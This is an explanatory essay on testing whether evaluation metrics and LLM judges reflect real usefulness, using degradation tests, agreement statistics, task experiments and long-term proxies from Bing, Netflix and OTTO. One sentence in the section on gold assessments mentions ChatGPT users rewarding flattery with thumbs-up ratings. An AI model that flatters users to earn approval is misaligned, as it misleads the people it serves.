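The hospital's metric already looks doubtful. Its instructions reward completeness but don't specify what a complete summary should contain, so including medical history from ten years ago might raise a summary's score. The team can test this before anyone uses the system.

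### Testing reliability

The simplest reliability test, an A/A test, runs the same evaluation twice on the same data. Resampling repeats the evaluation on different random selections of documents or users. A team that uses an LLM judge should also try small changes to the judge's prompt, since Thomas and colleagues cite research in which changing a single character altered a model's responses.

How analysts group the data can also change the result. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the results of live experiments differed by 20% depending on whether analysts averaged them by interaction, session or person.

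*What Matters in a Measure?* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024) describes a Bing metric that used new queries every day to pick up current events. It varied so much from day to day that it was largely useless for reporting, so the team later changed fewer of the queries. Another metric shifted because holidays affected the schedules and mood of the people who rated the results.

If the hospital's judge typically gives marks two points apart when it scores the same summary twice, a two-point difference between two summaries of one patient's notes means little. But a program that just counts the words in a summary would give perfectly repeatable scores, so repeatability doesn't show that a score measures quality.

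### When two metrics agree

Developers often defend a new metric by showing that it correlates with an established one. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues argue that a moderate correlation is usually best. A metric that correlates poorly with the established one may be measuring the wrong thing, while one that correlates almost perfectly adds no information, though it may still be useful if it is cheaper.

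Two metrics can also agree because both depend on the same irrelevant factor. Suppose two LLM judges give higher marks to longer summaries, and each judge's marks correlate with length at 0.8. If nothing else connects the two sets of marks, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if the longer summaries are no more useful. Thomas and colleagues give a search example, in which a relevance metric might agree with clicks only because both depend on whether the page title contains the search terms.

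Agreement with human ratings can mislead in the same way. Dai and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ernst and colleagues of metrics that compare summaries with references. The metrics correlated well with the SummEval ratings for fluency and consistency. But they failed to detect the damage when the researchers made the summaries ungrammatical by putting every verb into its dictionary form, or when they replaced every person's name with another name from the article.

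A metric can correlate with fluency without measuring it, because summaries that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. To correct for this, Ernst and colleagues sort the summaries into groups with similar ratings on another quality, calculate the correlation within each group, and average the results, giving larger groups more weight. A team that suspects its judges favour longer outputs could group outputs by length instead.

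### Making good outputs worse

A more direct test is to damage a good output in one known way and see whether its score falls. Thomas and colleagues call this controlled degradation. Nobody can make a system better at will, but anyone can make it worse. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a fault that would matter to the user, such as a missing dose, an off-topic item or a delayed answer.
2. Take a set of good outputs and introduce only that fault into a copy of each.
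3. Ask someone who knows the job to confirm that each copy is worse.
4. Score the originals and the copies, and record how often the copy scores lower and by how much.

Dai and colleagues recommend testing a summarisation metric on corrupted summaries first, before comparing it with human ratings.

The team can also vary the amount of damage. If it removes one, two and then three of a patient's five drug doses, the score should fall at each step. A score that stays level until the third dose is missing can't help the team fix summaries that omit only one. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) measures this with Spearman's rank correlation between the severity of damage and the average drop in the score. A correlation of 1 means the drop grew at every step.

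Developers can degrade a whole system too. Bing's developers have weakened spelling correction and synonym handling to test how well relevance labels reflected the damage. *GAUGE* (2026), which tests methods for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for release, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations with the same instructions and tools, changing only settings such as the maximum output length and the number of steps allowed. A check that did not use a language model gave the badly degraded configurations an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.65 for the rest. A metric that doesn't rank those configurations last is clearly faulty. However, a metric that detects such a large difference may still be unable to rank two close variants, as happened with ROUGE.

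The faults therefore need to be subtle enough to resemble real ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests LLM judges on 2,092 pairs of answers, with a planted error in one answer of each pair. The researchers regenerated an error up to three times if it was too obvious, but 431 pairs still did not meet their standard for subtlety. In 254 of these, the faulty answer left out something critical, so realistic omissions may be especially hard to create. Excluding all 431 pairs changed each judge's result on each part of the test by at most 2.4 points.

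A metric cannot detect faults that don't show up in its input. An LLM judge that receives only the text will give a summary the same mark whether it took one second or two minutes to arrive. The marks may still be useful, but the team has to measure the delay separately.

Degradations also cover only the faults that someone thought of. A company with a history of live experiments can add real examples. Dmitriev and Wu described in 2016 how Bing collected past experiments, including some with bugs that had harmed users. The original experimenters and evaluation specialists used evidence such as user studies and feedback to judge whether each change had been good or bad for searchers. A new metric should improve for the good changes and worsen for the bad ones.

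### Changes that should not matter

A score should also stay the same when an output changes in ways the user doesn't care about. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for LLM judges, reformats a response, rewords it, or changes its length while keeping its content. It also tests reversing the response's meaning, which should change the score.

A team needs both kinds of test, because a metric that gave every summary 70 would be stable under irrelevant changes but would never detect a missing dose.

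LLM judges can give consistent verdicts and still miss changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges using cut-offs that kept their verdicts stable under irrelevant changes. Stability was 0.945, but responsiveness to changes that should have mattered was only 0.319. The judges were better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. In patient notes, a judge with this weakness might miss a change from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

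*MAWILE* (2026), another set of tests for LLM judges, found that more accurate judges were often better at detecting meaningful damage but not necessarily more stable under irrelevant changes. It also warns that a judge could be stable in every test and still apply the wrong criteria.

Which changes are irrelevant depends on the user. A doctor with a minute per patient will mind an extra paragraph, though a researcher with a free afternoon may not. The hospital shouldn't treat length as irrelevant, so its reworded summaries have to stay about as long as the originals.

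### A rule for rejecting the hospital's metric

The hospital takes 100 sets of old notes, each with a summary that two doctors have checked. It changes copies of the summaries in five ways, three meant to make them worse and two meant to leave their quality the same. The doctors confirm which copies are worse than the originals and which are equally good. The table shows the results.

| Change | Type | Summaries whose mark fell | Average change in mark |
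|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the dose of a drug due overnight | Degradation | 93 of 100 | −8 |
| Reverse a trend, such as "potassium is rising" to "falling" | Degradation | 96 of 100 | −15 |
| Put five sentences of ten-year-old history before the urgent items | Degradation | 22 of 100 | +4 |
| Reword a sentence, keeping its facts and length | Irrelevant | – | 1.5 in either direction |
| Write times as "8 pm" instead of "20:00" | Irrelevant | – | 1.0 in either direction |

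Before scoring anything, the team agreed to reject the metric if either of these was true:

- For any one degradation, the mark fell on fewer than 90 of the 100 summaries.
- Either irrelevant change moved the mark, on average, by more than a quarter of the smallest average fall from a degradation.

The team rejects the metric because old history usually raised the score, as theory predicted. If the rule had averaged the results of the three degradations, the average drop of about six points would have hidden this problem.

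The threshold of 90 is a judgement about how many errors the hospital can accept. With only 100 summaries, a metric that detects a fault in exactly 90 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 83% to 94%.

The team rewrites the instructions so that the judge first lists what the doctor must do before morning, then checks the summary against that list and deducts marks for anything else. The team repeats the tests on 100 new sets of notes, because it could have fitted the new instructions to the old notes. This time the three degradations lower the mark on 94, 97 and 91 summaries, by averages of 12, 18 and 6 points. The irrelevant changes move the mark by no more than 1.2 points, so the metric passes.

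### Choosing the assessors

The hospital now knows that the metric detects three planted faults, but not whether its scores match doctors' judgments of ordinary summaries. To find out, the hospital needs gold assessments, which come from people who have the real need and know enough to judge whether a summary meets it.

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of assessor for search results and found low agreement. "Gold" assessors were experts who had created the search topic, "silver" assessors were experts in the task who had not created the topic, and "bronze" assessors were neither. For the hospital, a gold assessor would be the doctor who took over the patient that night, a silver assessor would be another doctor reading the notes a month later, and a bronze assessor would be a crowd worker.

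Gold assessments are expensive. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that judging a few tens of queries for a TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks. One solution is to collect a small gold set and use it to choose a cheaper source of judgements. Thomas and some of his colleagues did this with search results and found that an LLM agreed with the gold labels more often than their third-party human judges did. How well an assessor's judgements match gold ones matters more than whether the assessor is a person or a model.

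If the hospital collects gold assessments only from senior doctors on a surgical ward, it won't know whether the metric suits a junior doctor in intensive care. It may also need new assessments if the summariser starts to produce a different kind of output.

Assessors also need to read the source before judging a summary. Dai and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Yixin Liu and colleagues in which some people rated summaries without seeing the source, while others judged whether the summaries covered its important information. The two sets of results correlated at 0.926, which suggests that people asked about content may have been judging mostly by general appearance. The hospital should therefore ask each doctor to read the full notes and list the urgent actions before looking at a summary.

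### Choosing an agreement statistic

The statistic should match the decision that the team will make with the metric.

| Decision | Suitable statistic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a new version should replace the current one | The share of pairs in which the better output scores higher, and the average gap | The versions may differ only slightly |
| Which of many versions to choose | A rank measure that gives more weight to the top places, such as rank-biased overlap | Mistakes among the worst versions don't matter |
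| Which individual outputs to block or repair | Agreement on each output, and the share of bad outputs that the metric detects | A good average can hide a dangerous summary |

At Microsoft, Thomas and colleagues use pairs to check metrics for experiments, and accuracy on individual results to check metrics for finding faults.

Simple accuracy can mislead when bad outputs are rare, as in the example of librarians who buy one book in ten. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

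kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If doctors reject the 5% of summaries that omit an urgent action, a metric that accepts every summary agrees with them 95% of the time. Chance would produce the same agreement, so the metric's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle missing judgements and works with ratings as well as categories.

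The hospital wants to choose between versions, so it tests the metric on pairs of summaries. For each of 60 patients, the doctor who took over lists the urgent actions from the full notes, then says which of two summaries would have been more helpful. The metric matches the doctor's choice for 49 of the 60 pairs, or 82%.

### Reading individual cases

Thomas and colleagues say nothing can replace having informed people read both the cases where the metric seems right and those where it disagrees with the gold assessments. Most disagreements turn out to be noise, but some reveal a pattern. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Alaofi and colleagues of LLMs that judged search results, where overall agreement looked reasonable but close reading showed that simple keyword matches led the models to misjudge results.

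At the hospital, two doctors read the 11 disagreements. In six, the urgent item was only in the nursing notes, which nobody had given to the judge, so the judge treated the item as invented and marked down the better summary. In two others, the doctor who made the gold assessment had overlooked something, and the remaining three showed no pattern. The team could not have learned from the 82% agreement rate alone that the judge needed the nursing notes.

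### When gold assessments are wrong

Agreement with doctors may be a poor test of a metric if the doctors make mistakes. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, measured similar mistakes by TREC assessors, using near-identical documents that had been judged for the same topic. The assessors gave both documents the same judgement only 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the collection and the judgement scale.

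These figures exclude pairs in which the assessor judged both documents irrelevant, so agreement across all pairs would be higher. However, Scholer and colleagues expect assessors to be at least as inconsistent about documents that are similar in meaning but not near-copies.

A team can address some causes of the inconsistency. In three of the five collections, the documents in inconsistent pairs were significantly further apart in the judging order than those in consistent pairs. Assessors may have forgotten or changed their criteria in between. They also tended to repeat their previous answer. In an alternative procedure, assessors ran their own searches and judged the results in ranked order, which probably brought similar documents closer together. Inconsistency was 8% with this procedure and 16% with the usual one on the same topics, although the two procedures covered different documents.

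Inconsistent judgements don't always change which system scores higher. Slides by Ellen Voorhees of NIST describe an experiment in which three independent sets of judgements for 48 topics differed, but comparisons between systems remained stable. Scholer and colleagues found less stability when they ranked systems separately by the earlier and later judgements in each collection. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was between 0.40 and 0.70, so the rankings agreed on the order of about 70% to 85% of system pairs. Some of the difference between rankings probably came from the documents, because assessors of the older collections had judged them in order of news source.

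A team can allow for these errors by giving assessors some of the same cases twice. Suppose a doctor who chooses between two summaries gives the same answer on 80% of repeated pairs. If the errors are independent and equally likely each time, the error rate *e* satisfies

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.80

which gives *e* of about 11%. Even a perfect metric would then agree with the doctor only 89% of the time, so the hospital's 82% is better than it looks.

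This correction works only for random errors. If every doctor overlooks the same kind of problem, each will repeat the same mistake when asked again. Real users' honest ratings can also measure the wrong thing, as they did when ChatGPT users gave a thumbs-up to flattery.

### Whether the gap can be closed

The computer scientist Justin Zobel argued in 2022 that scores can never fully represent human activity. He wrote in his abstract, quoted in BCS IRSG's *The Limits of Batch Assessment of Retrieval Systems*, that "in batch experiments the human-machine gap cannot be closed". Better data or a better formula would therefore never turn an offline score into a measure of human satisfaction.

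Thomas and colleagues call this a reasonable hypothesis, but say it leaves open how small the gap must be and how to measure it. They also accept that some gap seems unavoidable, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Zobel's advice is also compatible with their approach. He recommends choosing a measure that fits the aim of the research when designing the experiment, and using something other than that measure to verify any result that comes from optimising it.

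How small the gap needs to be depends on the decision. The hospital could reasonably use its revised metric to reduce ten versions of the summariser to two, because a mistake would only mean losing a slightly better version. Releasing one of the two requires stronger evidence, because a doctor could act on a bad summary that night. The hospital has only compared marks with doctors' opinions, so it would need to test whether doctors who use the summaries take the right actions before releasing either version.

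## Testing whether a better score means a better result for users

The hospital can compare its last two summarisers without risk to patients by giving doctors old cases and checking their decisions. If the version with the higher offline score also leads to better decisions in this task experiment, the hospital has direct evidence that the score suits the job.

### Three tasks with news summaries

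*Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) tested whether news summaries helped people do three tasks. It compared full articles, human-written summaries and summaries from eight automatic systems. Six of these systems were language models, including BRIO, T0 and GPT-3, and the other two copied sentences from the article.

- **Question answering:** answer four questions about an article.
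- **Classification:** choose which of 11 topic tags fit an article.
- **Similarity:** rate how alike two articles are, from 1 to 4.

Ten graduate students did each task, using 100 articles or pairs of articles. Each student read the same number of texts from each system and saw only one version of any article, so they couldn't remember an answer from another version. The researchers also kept the summaries to similar lengths.

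The table shows the main results. The last row averages the published figures for the eight systems, and a lower similarity error is better.

| Text | Questions right | Time | Tags right | Time | Similarity error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 50.5% | 212 s | 88.3% | 73 s | 0.91 | 38 s |
| Human summary | 27.3% | 83 s | 91.3% | 34 s | 0.77 | 20 s |
| Automatic summaries | 23.6% | 89 s | 89.2% | 29 s | 1.05 | 22 s |

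Summaries saved a lot of time on every task. They did not worsen classification, but students who read automatic summaries answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as those who read the articles. The summary readers still gave slightly more correct answers per minute. That trade-off might suit someone gathering as many facts as possible, but not a doctor who needs one particular fact.

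Pu and colleagues conclude that summaries are especially useful for classification and similarity. But for similarity, students made smaller errors with summaries from BRIO, T0 and GPT-3 than with full articles, and larger errors with summaries from the other five systems.

The best system also depended on the task. Readers of BRIO's summaries answered 30.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 19.8% for GPT-3's, yet GPT-3 ranked near the top for classification. GPT-3 tended to describe a story in general terms. In one case it left out a man's name, his age and the dates, all of which BRIO included. Goyal and colleagues had found that readers preferred GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's for browsing the news. Both results could be right, since a person browsing may want the gist rather than the details needed to answer a question.

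Across the systems, results for question answering and classification were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. A team that tested its summariser on one of these tasks would have learned very little about how it performed on the other.

#### Which automatic scores matched the results

Pu and colleagues also compared 14 automatic scores with the students' results. The table gives the range of correlations for four of them. Embedding average compares the mean word embedding of a summary with that of the reference.

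| Score | Question answering | Classification | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.51 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.23 to 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Embedding average | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.56 |

ROUGE scores correlated strongly with question-answering results. This makes sense, because a summary that repeats the reference's names and numbers is likely to contain the answers. Some of the agreement may come from how the researchers wrote the questions, since they based one set on the reference summaries that ROUGE also uses. But ROUGE-1 still had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 with results on a second set, which they based on the full articles.

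The lower correlations are much less certain, because with only eight systems a correlation has to be above about 0.71 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. ROUGE-1 might therefore be a fair guide to usefulness for classification, or no guide at all. All the scores were also much worse at predicting whether an individual summary would help than at ranking systems by their averages.

The students were 22 to 26 years old and reading in a second language. The website prevented them from searching the text, which probably made the full articles slower to use than they would be in practice. A professional reader who could search the text might gain less from a summary.

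### Opinions instead of tasks

GPT-3 is now several generations old, so a developer would want similar experiments with current models. Some newer studies of AI summaries ask people what they think of the text instead of giving them a task that uses it.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants compare three abstracts of the same research paper: one written by people, one written by a language model, and one that a model edited from the human version. They rate each abstract's information quality and their trust in it. To test the effect of disclosure, the study lets some participants know who wrote each abstract and has others guess. The ratings could help a publisher decide whether to label AI abstracts, but a reader's trust in an abstract doesn't show that they have understood the paper.

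*Investigating the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* (2025) sets out two experiments on short briefings that explain research to software engineers. Researchers judge whether the briefings match the original research, and practitioners judge how useful and easy to understand they seem. Neither group knows whether a person or a model wrote each briefing, which prevents prejudice about AI from affecting the ratings. However, the ratings can't show whether an engineer would make a better choice after reading a briefing.

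Researchers have practical reasons to settle for opinions. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) lists the time and expense of task experiments, the difficulty of finding enough suitable users and the need for a realistic setting. It describes BT-Nurse, a system that summarised twelve hours of patient data for hospital staff. Researchers tested it on a ward with live data, but for ethical reasons they couldn't run a task experiment on patients under treatment, so they asked staff whether the summaries were understandable, accurate and clinically useful.

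Testing on old cases avoids most of the ethical problem. The hospital could give each doctor some cases with summaries from version A, some with summaries from version B and some with the full notes, and never show a doctor the same case twice. It would count the urgent actions that doctors missed after one minute. If doctors missed something in 10% of cases with version A and 5% with version B, the rule of thumb for live experiments gives about 440 cases per version. In practice the hospital would need somewhat more, because one doctor's decisions are not independent.

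### Customer support after launch

Task experiments take place under artificial conditions, so a system that helps in one might still make little difference when people use it at work. Braun (2026) describes a customer-support system that had strong intrinsic scores but did not measurably improve operational metrics after deployment.

That result is consistent with the scores measuring the wrong thing, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that they do. Suppose a support tool saves one minute on a ten-minute ticket, but customers' questions about a product launched the same month add a minute to the average ticket. Handling time stays at ten minutes, so the tool appears to have done nothing. In a quiet month, a useless tool could appear to help. Collecting more tickets wouldn't solve either problem, because the new product or the quiet month affects all of them.

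A company can avoid this by giving the tool to randomly chosen agents and not to the rest. *COTA* (2018) reports such an experiment with thousands of support agents. The tool suggested a category for each ticket and a template for the reply. Agents who had it took about 10% less time per ticket, and their customers were equally satisfied or slightly more so. This experiment is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a new product would have affected both groups. Its result doesn't contradict Braun's, since the systems and workplaces were different.

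*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence for a newer AI support agent that deals with customers directly. Experts judged whether the agent's answers and actions met the customer's needs. They found at least one error in 9.3% of conversations with the new agent, compared with 25.9% in the control group. Most of the improvement came from fewer actions unrelated to the customer's needs. Unrelated advice became slightly more common, though this could be due to chance.

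The company monitored the agent for about five weeks after launch. The automation rate was 84.4% to 87.8% in the four full weeks, up from 80.8% in the live experiment. There was no control group by then, so we can't tell whether the agent improved or customers asked easier questions. Monitoring is still useful for spotting a sudden failure, but the live experiment is better evidence that the new agent made fewer mistakes.

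### Clicks and purchases at OTTO

A live experiment can also test the offline metric. The company releases several versions with different offline scores to different users, then checks whether the versions with higher scores produce better results for users.

Testing whether a better offline score gives users a better result usually requires building and running several models. Wilm and Normann needed only one for their experiment at the retailer OTTO. They trained it to predict both which product a shopper would click next and whether the shopper would order it. An extra input set how much weight the model gave each objective, so they could change its recommendations without retraining it.

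The researchers randomly divided OTTO's users into five equal groups, each with a different weighting, and ran the experiment for two weeks in 2024. Each group received about 5.3 million impressions. They had already calculated two offline metrics for each weighting. One was Recall@20 for clicked products, and the other was order density, the share of the clicked products in the model's top 20 that shoppers went on to order.

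| Offline metric | Live result | Change in live result per 1% rise in metric | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per impression | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Recall@20 | Purchases per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |
| Order density | Purchases per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |

Recall@20 was a good guide for a team that wanted more clicks, but higher scores went with a lower chance that each click would end in a purchase.

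It was still useful for total sales. In an invented example, 50,000 clicks lead to 1,000 purchases, a rate of 2%. If Recall@20 rises by 1%, OTTO's results imply about 50,450 clicks and a purchase rate of 1.996%, which gives 1,007 purchases. The shop sells more, but only about 1.6% of the extra clicks lead to a purchase. This is good for a shop that wants sales and doesn't mind extra browsing, but could be bad for one that pays for each click or wants to save its customers time.

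Because assignment was random, the weighting probably caused these differences. But all five groups used the same model, and their scores varied only because of a trade-off between clicks and orders. If a new model raised Recall@20 another way, such as by recommending more bestsellers, purchases per click might change differently. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the analysis treated every impression as a separate observation even though one shopper can account for many. This matters most for the fall in purchases per click, the least certain of the four results.

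### When more clicks mean fewer return visits

OTTO could count sales within two weeks, but many companies want to improve results that take much longer to appear, such as whether customers are still using the service next year. Live experiments are usually too short to measure these. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Companies therefore use proxies in live experiments as well as in offline tests.

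A behaviour can be a poor proxy for a long-term result even when the two go together. For example, people who click more may be more likely to return next month, but clicks can still be a poor early sign of return visits. The table illustrates this with an invented news site that has equal numbers of frequent and occasional readers, before and after it switches to misleading headlines.

| Readers | Weekly clicks, honest headlines | Weekly clicks, misleading headlines | Returning, honest headlines | Returning, misleading headlines |
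|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10 | 12 | 90% | 85% |
| Occasional | 2 | 3 | 40% | 35% |
| Average | 6 | 7.5 | 65% | 60% |

With either kind of headline, people who click more are more likely to return. But switching to misleading headlines raises clicks by 25% and lowers the share of people who return from 65% to 60%. Frequent readers click and return because they like the site, so the correlation comes from differences between people. The company can't use it to predict what will happen if it makes the same people click more.

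This is the surrogate paradox, and it can happen even when the proxy and the result are strongly correlated across users.

#### How often results reverse

Sigerson and colleagues found that most of the experts did not consider reversals a common problem. In 200 live experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also thought that published examples exaggerate the problem, because reversals make interesting reading.

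These results mostly concern the same measure at two different times, such as visits this week and visits in six months. A company that substitutes clicks for visits takes a larger risk. For this reason, the experts often found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the long-term result itself. That isn't always available, though. A travel site, for example, can't rely on first-week bookings, because someone may book a holiday only once a year.

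Reversals were more common for changes to the quality of content, which is where a misleading headline would belong. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples:

- Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but above the comparison group's after three months.
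- Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, a controlled degradation on live users. People put more effort into rewriting their queries, which could look like engagement, but gradually came back less often.

A two-month experiment might have been too short to show the reversal at Facebook. The Netflix figure is therefore reassuring about decisions that would change within two months, but it provides little evidence about slower harm. Platforms also tend to stop experiments early when the results are clearly bad, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop.

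### Comparing effects across past experiments

A company can compare past experiments instead of users, measuring how each change affected clicks and return visits. If changes that raised clicks also tended to raise return visits, clicks are a better-supported proxy. In the headline example, this method would reveal a problem if the company had tried enough different kinds of headline.

But the company only has estimates of the true effects, based on the users who happened to be in each experiment. If a few more devoted readers land in the group with the new version by chance, that group will click more and return more, even if the change did nothing. The estimates for clicks and return visits then share some error. Sigerson and colleagues explain that analysts can see this by randomly relabelling the users in old experiments. None of the relabelled comparisons has a real effect, yet the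 estimated effects on the two measures still rise and fall together.

Suppose the true effects on clicks and return visits are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The sampling error has a variance of 4 for each measure and a covariance of 3.2 between them. The variances add up, and so do the covariances, so the company would observe a correlation of

(0 + 3.2) ÷ √((1 + 4) × (1 + 4)) = 3.2/5 = 0.64

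Clicks look like a fairly good proxy, although effects on clicks don't predict effects on return visits. More experiments of the same size would only make the company more confident in the observed correlation of 0.64. Larger experiments would help because they have less sampling error. With ten times as many users in each, the observed correlation would fall to 0.32/1.4, or about 0.23.

The error can even hide a harmful relationship. If the true correlation were −0.5, the company would observe (−0.5 + 3.2)/5 = 0.54.

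#### Subtracting the shared error

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe corrections that they developed at Netflix. The simplest starts from the fact that a company can measure the shared error very precisely, since it depends on how the two measures vary together across individual users, and the company has data on millions of them. For an experiment with *n* users split equally between two versions,

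true covariance = observed covariance − 4Ω/*n*

where Ω is the covariance between the two measures across users. The 4 appears because each version has *n*/2 users, so each contributes an error of 2Ω/*n* to the difference between them. The same formula corrects the variances, with Ω standing for each measure's own variance.

In the example, the company would subtract 4 from each observed variance of 5, and 3.2 from the observed covariance of 3.2. This leaves variances of 1 and a covariance of 0, which are the true values.

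Bibaut and colleagues tested the correction on 96 comparisons from Netflix experiments. They reduced each experiment to one million users and fitted a line relating the short-term effects to the long-term ones. The line was about 50% steeper than with 15 million users, which suggests that shared error was exaggerating the relationship. Their correction reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%. But they treated their own corrected estimate from the full data as the true value, so the test couldn't detect a mistake that affected the corrected estimates from both the reduced and full data.

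In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), Google researchers instead fitted a statistical model that separates real differences between experiments from the error within each one. Sigerson and colleagues conclude from that paper and from *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) that the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. With more users, a company can use a proxy that responds less clearly to each change but follows the long-term result more closely.

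#### Using different users for the two measurements

Another correction avoids subtraction. The company randomly splits the users in each old experiment into two halves, then measures the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on return visits in the other. A surplus of devoted readers in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the errors are independent. However, each estimate is noisier because it uses only half the users.

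A more direct test uses the same idea to estimate how much the company would have gained by using this proxy to make its past decisions. Suppose it had launched every change that appeared to raise clicks. With the numbers in the first example, and normally distributed effects and errors, the average gain measured from the same users' return visits would be 1.14, but the real average gain would be zero. This overestimate is known as the winner's curse, and it occurs because the company launches changes partly because of lucky errors, then counts the same luck as a benefit.

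Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid this by using data from some of the users to make each decision and data from the rest to measure the long-term result. They repeat the process with different splits and average the results. When they applied the method to 123 past experiments at Netflix, they estimated that a new decision rule would have increased the total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

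#### When subtraction makes the choice worse

A company that only wants to choose the best of several proxies may do better if it doesn't subtract all the shared error. Provenzano (2026) explains this in *The Noise Is the Signal* with two proxies, A and B.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance with the long-term result | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shared error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

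Proxy A is better, and it ranks first with or without the correction. But the company has to estimate the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments. Subtracting the shared error shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing the uncertainty in those estimates. To rank the proxies as reliably as before the correction, the company would need an estimation error a quarter as large, which takes 16 times as many experiments.

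Provenzano, who works at the retailer Zalando, studied 262 experiments from one consumer platform and 69 possible proxies for profit. In simulations based on that data, ranking the proxies by uncorrected correlations put 82% of pairs in the right order. Methods that removed all of the shared error ordered 64% to 73% of pairs correctly. The best method, which corrected only for the error in the proxy itself, ordered 85% correctly.

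This happened because the shared error contained useful information. On this platform, measures that were closely related to profit across customers also tended to be the ones on which the experiments' effects followed their effects on profit. Effects on profit were very hard to measure, and only about a tenth of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences between experiments. Tests on real experiments not used for the ranking put the methods in a similar order, but no single difference was statistically significant.

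This result doesn't make correlation across users a safe guide. If a company's past changes included many misleading headlines, the shared error would favour clicks when the evidence should count against them. Provenzano advises companies to check their own experiments before deciding whether to correct for this error. A ranking of proxies can be right even if every proxy on it is poor, so a company that wants to know whether its best proxy is good enough still has to account for the shared error. When Provenzano used the same customers to make decisions and to measure their benefits, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562.

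#### Whether the next experiment resembles the old ones

All of these methods assume that the next change will work like the past ones. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a proxy chosen from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on ranking. One described how a team could break a proxy on purpose. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

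Many companies have run too few long experiments to learn an early proxy for long-term results. Even a few are useful for checking a proxy, though, because the company can see whether using it would have led to the right decision.

### What live experiments miss

#### Slow effects

An experiment can end before most of the effect has appeared. Participants in the workshop said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady exponential rate, it will reach only about 15% of that size after one week and 28% after two. A team might discard a valuable change because the early effect was too small to detect.

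Early effects can also be larger than long-term ones. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first. The long-term gain was 2.5%, presumably because people got used to the badges.

Running the experiment for longer helps, but the product often changes in the meantime. A company that keeps improving a new design for a year measures a series of designs, and may not be able to tell which of them caused the result.

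#### People outside the test

An experiment includes only the people who visit while it is running. Suppose half of a site's users visit every day and half visit once a month. A one-week experiment will include all of the daily users but only about 23% of the monthly ones, so daily users will make up 81% of the sample.

If a new design raises satisfaction by 2 points among daily users and lowers it by 3 among monthly users, the experiment will show an average gain of about 1 point, even though satisfaction across all users will have fallen by half a point. The company could correct for this by giving the monthly users in the sample more weight, but it can't do the same for people who never visited during the experiment or who join later.

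A system may also affect people who don't use it. The hospital's doctors read the summaries, but its patients bear most of the consequences. An experiment that recorded only what doctors did with the software would miss the effects on patients.

#### The wrong outcome

Random assignment can show what a change caused, but someone still has to decide which results to count. A shop that counts units sold will treat a returned jacket as a success unless it subtracts returns. The profit measure in Provenzano's study covered the experiment and the next four weeks, so it would miss a customer who became dissatisfied after two months.

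Suppose the hospital runs a live experiment and measures how long doctors spend on each handover. A summary that leaves out the stopped blood thinner takes less time to read and gives the doctor one less thing to do, so it would score better. The hospital would also have to count missed actions, and decide before the experiment how many minutes saved, if any, would justify one more missed action.
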